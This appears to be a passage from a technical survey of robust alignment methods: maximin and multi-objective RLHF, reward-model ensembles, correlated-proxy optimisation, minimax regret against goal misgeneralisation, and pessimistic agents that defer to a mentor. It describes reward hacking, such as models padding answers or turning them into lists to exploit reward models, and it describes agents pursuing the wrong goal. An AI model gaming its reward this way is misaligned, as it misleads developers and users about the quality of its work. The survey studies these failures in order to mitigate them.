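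The distilled version is an ordinary model that Son and colleagues fine-tuned on RMOD's responses to 16,000 prompts. Its win rate is statistically indistinguishable from RMOD's, and it generates text ten times as fast. A developer with a fixed list of rewards would probably prefer it, but would have to retrain it if the list changed.

In another test, the model wrote one-sentence comments on everyday situations, with rewards for up to ten values such as autonomy and compassion. RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than equal weights throughout, but both methods did worse as the number of values grew. Some decline is unavoidable because adding a reward cannot raise the best achievable minimum. When Son and colleagues added the values in reverse order, the minimum was already lower with two values, which suggests that a few difficult values cause much of the decline.

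In a test with four rewards that rarely conflict, RMOD scored higher than equal weights on every one. A policy that maximised the average reward could not score lower than another policy on all four, so the equal-weights method must have failed to maximise the average. This may be because of errors in the value functions or because the method picks one block at a time.

### Mixing finished models

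*MPO* uses a single set of weights for all prompts and applies it to whole models. The developer first trains a separate language model $\pi_k$ for each reward, by ordinary RLHF or direct preference optimisation. The max-min policy is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\prod_{k}\pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k},$$

where $Z_w(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This follows from the KL-regularised solution. Each finished model is the reference model multiplied by an exponential of its reward, so adding weighted rewards is the same as multiplying the models raised to those weights. The developer no longer needs the rewards themselves.

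With the zero point that *MPO* uses, the mixture is the policy that minimises the largest KL divergence from any of the finished models. For example, if one model gives a short reply 90% of the time and another gives it 20% of the time, the weights are 0.48 and 0.52, and the mixture gives the short reply 58% of the time, which makes its KL divergence from both models equal.

To find the weights, the algorithm minimises the average of $\log Z_w(x)$ by mirror descent:

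1. Start with equal weights.
2. Draw a prompt and 40 responses from the reference model, and use them to estimate how $\log Z_w(x)$ changes with each weight.
3. Multiply each weight by an exponential of minus its estimated slope, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
4. Repeat, and return the average of the weights over all rounds.

One part of the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over *T* rounds. Another is inversely proportional to the number of responses per prompt, and arises because the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate. The printed algorithm leaves out a division by each response's reference probability, which is needed because the responses come from the reference model.

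In the test of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour where MaxMin-RLHF did no better than equal weights, the mixture had the highest minimum win rate at both penalties. It reached 53.1% at β = 0.5 and 46.3% at β = 0.1, which are 3.1 and 1.5 points above the equal-weight average. The second figure is below 50%, so at the weaker penalty the GPT judges still found the mixture less helpful than the model before training.

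These differences are small, and *MPO* doesn't report how many prompts it used to measure them. With 400, the number in its film-review experiment, each win rate would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. The humour results also suggest a good deal of noise. At β = 0.1 the weight on the humour model fell almost to zero, leaving a mixture of the helpful and harmless models. The judges found each of those models less funny than the original, with win rates of 39.1% and 46.3%, but found the mixture funnier, with a win rate of 54.1%.

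A test that removed one model at a time is more convincing. At β = 0.5, the full mixture beat the original model on all three reward models, by 0.05 to 0.19 standard deviations. Removing any one of the three models from the mixture lowered the matching reward below the original model's level.

Mixing the models avoids another round of reinforcement learning, but the system needs more memory and compute to run because every model has to stay loaded and process every token. Sampling exactly from the formula would also require normalising over all possible responses. Multiplying the models' probabilities token by token is practical, but it generally produces a different policy from the one the formula defines.

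### A small portfolio of models

A developer doesn't need one compromise if users can choose between models. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, look for a small set of models that contains a nearly optimal one for every possible weighting of the rewards. Let $J_w(\pi)$ be a policy's weighted reward minus its penalty. For every *w*, the portfolio must contain a policy π with

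$$J_w(\pi)\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\max_{\pi'}J_w(\pi')-\delta,$$

where the developer sets the tolerances ε and δ through two parameters of the algorithm.

The algorithm lays a grid over the weightings and trains a new model only where the existing models might not be good enough. It can often check this without training, because the best achievable score is a convex function of the weights. Suppose the best score is 2 when only helpfulness counts and 1 when only safety counts. At equal weights, the best score can be at most 1.5. If one of the two models already scores 1.45 there, a third could add no more than 0.05, so the algorithm skips that point. At the end, it removes any model whose weightings the others cover.

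The theorem also bounds the size of the portfolio, but the bound is loose. With a tolerance of ε = 0.2 and a fairly fine grid near the edges, it allows 556 models for two rewards and over 230,000 for three. The portfolios in the experiments had between three and six models. In a task with four rewards, the grid had 14,911 weightings, but Kim and colleagues trained only 11 or 12 models and kept five.

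At the same final size, these portfolios usually had a smaller worst shortfall than ones built from evenly spaced or random weights. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since it could train more models than it kept. But evenly spaced weights can produce models that give nearly the same answers. For the prompt "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?", the model at equal weights answered almost identically to the model at one of the two extremes. The algorithm instead chose weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which gave an answer different from both.

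The guarantee covers weighted sums of the rewards but not their minimum. In the earlier example, where the actions have rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the first two form a perfect portfolio because at least one of them is optimal for any given weighting, yet each leaves one reward at zero. The minimax theorem gives a weaker guarantee. If the developer draws a model from the portfolio at random with suitable probabilities, the lowest expected penalised reward comes within the same tolerances of the maximin value. In the example, drawing each of the two actions half the time raises the lowest expected reward to 1.5. If users choose their own models, the portfolio helps only if each user's values resemble some weighting of the rewards and the user can recognise the right model.

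### Objectives as separate players

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, replace the single adversary with one player for each objective. The idea comes from economics, where a common-agency game is one in which several parties, called principals, pay the same agent to act in their interest. Here the agent is the language model. Before each token, objective *j* offers an incentive $y^j$ for every candidate token, and the model responds to the total *Y* with

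$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ \pi_0(a)\,e^{Y(a)/\tau},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the unmodified model and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. If $q^j$ is the objective's own score for each token and $w^j$ the weight that the user gives it, the objective picks its offer to maximise the expected value of $w^jq^j-y^j$. It wants the model to choose tokens that it scores highly, but it pays for the incentive.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy at equilibrium is unique. This policy may not be close to the best policy for the weighted sum, because each objective can rely on the others to pay. Suppose there are two equally likely tokens, τ is 0.1, and the weighted scores favour the first token by 1. The table shows how often the model chooses the first token.

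| Who offers incentives | Probability of the better token |
|---|---|
| Nobody (ordinary weighted sum) | above 99.9% |
| One objective worth 1 | 88% |
| Two identical objectives worth 0.5 each | 77% |
| Four identical objectives worth 0.25 each | 59% |

Splitting an objective into identical parts leaves the weighted sum unchanged but moves the policy towards the original model. A developer who lists "harmless" and "safe" separately would therefore get a different result from one who combines them.

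Another theorem in the paper describes the equilibrium as the best policy for the weighted sum after two penalties, one for KL divergence and one for making any token much rarer than before. The formula multiplies both penalties by the number of objectives. For two identical objectives, it gives 75%, while solving the game directly gives 77%. Doubling only the second penalty would give the correct 77%. Under either version, the user's weights are fixed and no player protects the worst-served objective, so an objective with a small weight can end up with a very low reward.

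The other guarantees are conditional. If the algorithm converges, it stops at a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. By a separate stability theorem, small errors in the scores cause only small changes in the policy if τ is large enough. With two objectives and the 50 candidate tokens used in the experiments, τ would have to be about two million times a bound on the gap between an objective's weighted scores and its offers, but the experiments set τ to 0.1.

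Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts with Alpaca-7B, an older open model, and rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured hypervolume, the area of reward combinations that a method's results match or beat as the user's weights vary. The method scored 261 and its best rival 114. With three objectives and a different model, the method scored 7.26 and the one rival tested scored 7.17. The method always outputs the most probable token, so the experiments, like RMOD's, do not run the randomised policy that the theory describes.

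## Several guesses at one reward

A developer who wants only one thing, such as helpful answers, may still train several reward models for it, because any single model could be wrong. In maximin optimisation, the developer then scores each policy by the lowest of the models' estimates, to guard against errors in the models rather than unfairness to a group.

Errors in a reward model matter because RLHF shifts the policy towards responses whose scores are too high, which is how reward hacking happens. If a response's score is 1 point too high, the factor $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ by which RLHF multiplies its reference probability is 2.7 times too large at β = 1 and about 22,000 times too large at β = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the resulting loss of true reward and shows that it grows as the errors grow and as the KL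 penalty weakens.

### Taking the lowest score

The table gives invented scores from three reward models for three responses.

| Response | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Mean minus half the variance | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.97 | 1.96 | 1.8 |
| Off-topic answer | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 2.37 | −3.01 | −0.1 |
| Padded list | 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.87 | 2.85 | 2.6 |

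If the policy can only give one of the first two answers, Model 1 overrates the off-topic answer so badly that the mean score also favours it. Choosing by the lowest score avoids this error because the other two models don't share it. The variance penalty also avoids it, since the three models disagree widely about that answer. But once the padded list is available, all three rules select it, because every model overrates it by about the same amount.

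Taking the lowest score for each response and averaging over the policy's responses gives the expected minimum, which a developer can optimise with ordinary RLHF. If each response has at least one reward model that doesn't overrate it, the expected minimum is a lower bound on the policy's true reward. But this bound can rise while the true reward falls. For example, training might raise the bound from 0 to 1 while the true reward drops from 3 to 1.5.

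Adding models helps only if they make different errors. Suppose each of five models overrates 10% of bad responses, independently of the others. All five then overrate only one bad response in 100,000, and a search through 1,000 bad responses has about a 1% chance of finding one. But if 1% of bad responses contain something that all five models overrate, such as padding, the same search is almost certain to find one, even with a sixth model that shares the weakness.

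### Two experiments from 2023

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of such groups of reward models, known as ensembles, in RLHF. It used a method from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. The gold model labels the training comparisons. It can also score any response, so researchers can see when the policy's "true" reward starts to fall.

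The gold model had seven billion parameters, and most of the reward models that learned from it had 44 million. Each ensemble contained five models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. Coste and colleagues ran their main comparisons both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They compared three ways of combining the five models' scores, which were the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

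In one set of tests, the policy generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, and the one with the highest score was kept. All three rules raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it eventually declined under the mean when the labels were noisy.

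When the policy was trained with PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced reward hacking but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to do the same, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, and usually better than ensembles of three.

These tests suited ensembles because randomly flipped labels don't consistently favour any feature of a response. Human annotators, however, may share a preference for long or confident answers.

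Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data to test where an ensemble's diversity comes from. They pretrained five language models (trained them from scratch on general text) at each of three sizes. For each of three tasks, they then turned every language model into five reward models, which gave them 25 per size. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in the later training on preferences.

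Eisenstein and colleagues gave the reward models a common zero point by adding a small penalty when the scores for a pair of responses didn't sum to zero.

On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. But two models with separate pretraining chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. The next table shows how often the best of a set of summaries beat a summary from the original policy, according to a larger reward model.

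| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

The choice among the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum was worse overall, although it did slightly better than the mean for summaries when the reward models were small. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from combining several models, with little from taking the worst case.

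Some reward hacking survived even with separate pretraining. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after RLHF with an ensemble, about 50% of the model's responses were. When models were trained for summary quality, their summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When they were trained for factual accuracy, their summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that makes few claims contains few errors.

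Eisenstein and colleagues say that all the members of an ensemble rated these changes as improvements. They used the mean in this analysis, so they didn't directly test the minimum. The minimum might have helped with lists, because only three of the five models led to a share near 50% when used alone. It could not have helped where all five models rewarded the same change.

### Why the minimum and the mean often agree

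Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if each reward model is right on average, the loss from training on the mean of *n* models shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. They assume bounded rewards and models drawn independently from the same source, and they leave systematic errors to future work. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share. Averaging five models reduces the typical error by 55% if their errors are fully independent, but by only 23% if half the variance of each model's error is common to all of them. In the latter case, averaging any number of models reduces the typical error by at most 29%.

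The theorem doesn't cover the minimum, which is too low even when every model is right on average. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true reward. That lowers the score by about 0.23 for a familiar response whose errors have a standard deviation of about 0.2, and by about 2.3 for an unusual response whose errors have a standard deviation of about 2. So the minimum acts much like the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. This helps explain why the rules often give similar results, and why none of them corrects an error that all the models share.

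Most later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) takes the minimum over several small output layers attached to one shared language model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which small add-on networks (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers. Sharing most of a network saves memory, but the results on pretraining suggest that it also makes shared errors more likely.

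Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, compared the minimum with a wider range of rules. He split the judgment of a response into twelve principles, such as factuality and relevance. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on each principle, and he trained a separate reward model on each set of comparisons. He then combined the scores by seven rules:

- a weighted sum
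- the minimum
- a soft minimum, which gives low scores most of the weight
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance
- a lower quantile, covering the worst third of the scores
- the median
- the *n*-th root of the product.

All seven rules produced better models than training on a single reward model, but Williams could not distinguish the differences between them from noise. The test used a small model, GPT-2-medium, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, so a larger test might find a difference. Bakker and colleagues had likewise found little difference between using the average and the minimum to select consensus statements. Williams's principles are not strictly guesses at the same reward, but some of them correlate strongly, and the choice of rule matters less when the scores rise and fall together.

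### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

An ensemble can reveal only those errors on which its members disagree. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead starts from one available reward, the proxy, and lets the adversary choose any true reward with a given correlation to it. It uses the definition of reward hacking from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), in which the proxy correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, but optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy does.

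Rescale the proxy and the true reward to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. If ρ is their correlation, the true reward must have the form

$$\rho\,\hat r+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;u,$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy and *u* is any reward with the same mean and variance that is uncorrelated with it. The adversary picks *u* to be low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy did. The worst expected reward is then

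$$\rho\,\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]^2}.$$

Here χ² measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average of (ratio − 1)², weighted by the reference frequencies, where the ratio is the frequency of each situation and action pair under the new policy divided by its frequency under the reference policy. Part of this movement, $\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]^2$, is in the direction of the proxy reward, and the adversary can exploit only the rest.

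Suppose the reference policy plays four actions equally often, their proxy rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and ρ is 0.7.

| Policy | Proxy reward | χ² | Worst true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four actions equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First two actions equally | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| First action only | 1 | 3 | −0.31 |

The last two policies score the same under the proxy, but playing only the first action is riskier, because the true rewards of the first two actions could be −0.31 and 1.71 and the correlation would still be 0.7. The worst-case objective therefore favours a policy that mixes actions with high proxy rewards to limit this risk. If an action never occurs under the reference policy, the correlation doesn't constrain its reward, so the adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low.

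This covers errors that every available reward model shares, but the set may also contain absurd rewards, which can make the policy too cautious. Liu and colleagues offer a narrower version, in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. In a traffic simulation, for example, the features include commuting time and the distance between cars.

They tested both versions against the method from *Correlated Proxies*, which maximises the proxy minus a penalty based on χ². The tasks included controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, managing blood glucose and training a language model. Their methods achieved competitive true rewards and higher worst-case rewards. The higher worst-case rewards are partly to be expected, because only their methods train policies to maximise the worst case. The narrower version did worse when the true reward depended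 on features missing from training.

The main practical difficulty is choosing ρ, because nobody can measure the correlation with an unknown reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and chose ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

### One hopeless guess

A single bad estimate can also dominate a minimum. Suppose a developer has four guesses at the true reward and can keep the current policy, make a moderate improvement or gamble on a large change. All three options score badly under guess 4.

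| Policy | Guess 1 | Guess 2 | Guess 3 | Guess 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 2 | 2 | 2 | −10 |
| Improve | 6 | 5 | 4 | −9.9 |
| Gamble | 10 | 8 | −1 | −9.8 |

Maximin's choice depends on guess 4, even though the policies differ little under that guess. It chooses the gamble because the gamble does 0.1 better under guess 4, although it does worse under guess 3 by a much larger margin. If the small differences under guess 4 were reversed, maximin would keep the current policy and give up a clear improvement under the other three guesses.

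The next table compares four remedies. Bold marks each rule's choice.

| Rule | Keep | Improve | Gamble | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −10 | −9.9 | **−9.8** | A hopeless guess decides |
| Second-lowest score (a lower quantile) | 2 | **4** | −1 | Ignores the lowest guess even if it is right |
| Soft minimum, *T* = 5 | −4.27 | **−3.69** | −3.86 | The choice depends on *T* |
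| Lowest gain over the current policy | 0 | **0.1** | −3 | A guess that opposes every change decides |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 8 | **4** | 5 | An inflated guess decides |

The soft minimum here is $-T\log$ of the average of $e^{-r/T}$ over the four guesses. At *T* = 1 it is so close to the true minimum that it also selects the gamble. Williams instead averages the scores with weights proportional to $e^{-r/T}$. This average can fall when one of the scores rises. At *T* = 1, it is 0.24 for scores of 0 and 2 but only 0.03 for scores of 0 and 5, because the higher score loses most of its weight.

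Subtracting the current policy's score corrects for guess 4's low overall scores. But if guess 4 scored the current policy slightly higher than both changes, the rule would keep the current policy, just as Syed and Schapire's apprentice sometimes had to copy the expert.

Minimax regret ignores guess 4 because all the choices score about the same under it. But it brings back the problem that ensembles are meant to solve. Suppose guess 1 is a faulty reward model that scores the gamble at 100. The largest regret is then 98 for keeping the policy, 94 for improving it and 5 for gambling, so the rule selects the gamble. Taking the minimum score across the guesses would ignore the inflated score. Minimax regret is therefore a better fit when the developer trusts the reward and is uncertain about something else.

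### Minimax regret and the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a case of this kind. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. In their main example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always goes to the corner does almost as well as one that goes to the cheese.

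Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, and finding it gives a reward of 1. A policy of always going to the corner averages 0.99, which is 0.01 below the best possible average. If the cheese is always elsewhere after training, the same policy gets nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy can count as nearly optimal on average and still pursue the wrong goal everywhere, when the situations that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one are no more common in training than the error allowed in training.

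Their remedy is an adversary that picks the mazes where the mouse's regret is largest. A mouse that ignores the cheese has a regret of 1 in any maze with the cheese away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the mouse changes its behaviour. If the mouse can see which maze it is in, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each maze, and therefore under any mix of mazes it meets later.

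Plain maximin lacks this guarantee. If walls enclose the cheese in one maze, every policy earns 0 there. The adversary can keep choosing that maze, and the mouse learns nothing from it. Regret in that maze is zero, so a regret-maximising adversary has no reason to choose it.

In experiments with randomly generated grid worlds, agents trained on a fixed distribution of mazes learned the wrong goal. Agents trained against regret-based adversaries were more robust, especially with the more advanced methods, but still sometimes learned the wrong goal. Current methods don't always find the minimax regret policy, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't always hold for the agents they produce.

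The theorem also assumes that the developer can create the revealing situations and reward the agent correctly in them. A simulator can move cheese around a maze, but a developer may not be able to simulate the situations that matter for a more general agent. The reward may be least reliable in unusual situations, as it often is for language models. If the agent can't see everything relevant about its situation, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

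### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter extend the worst case from rewards to models of the whole world. Their agent has many such models, each predicting both observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it lists the most probable models until their total probability passes a threshold, then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over that list. A higher threshold makes the list longer and the agent more pessimistic.

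For example, suppose one model predicts that everything will continue as usual whatever the agent does. A second makes the same predictions, except that rewards drop to zero forever after some event that has never happened. Until the event happens, no observation can change the models' relative probabilities. If the second starts out 100 times less probable than the first, their probabilities therefore stay at about 1% and 99%. A threshold of 99.5% keeps both on the list, so the agent avoids the event if it has a better option under the second model, even though it has never seen the event's consequences.

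Cohen and Hutter prove that if an agent is pessimistic enough, the probability that it avoids causing unprecedented events of this kind can be as close to 1 as the designer wants. The designer doesn't have to list the dangerous events in advance. But the agent's models must include the true one and others in which the events are disastrous.

So much caution would normally stop the agent from exploring, since it would rarely try anything with an uncertain result. Cohen and Hutter therefore let it hand decisions to a mentor, such as a human or an existing safe policy, and learn from the results. They prove that the probability of asking the mentor approaches zero, and that the agent's performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's.

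The guarantee has drawbacks. It doesn't ensure that the agent will ever do better than the mentor, and a higher threshold can make the agent depend on the mentor for longer. The mentor can also cause an unprecedented event, after which the agent no longer counts it as unprecedented. The agent is also an idealisation with unlimited computing power, because at every step it has to weigh an enormous class of world models and plan against the worst of them.
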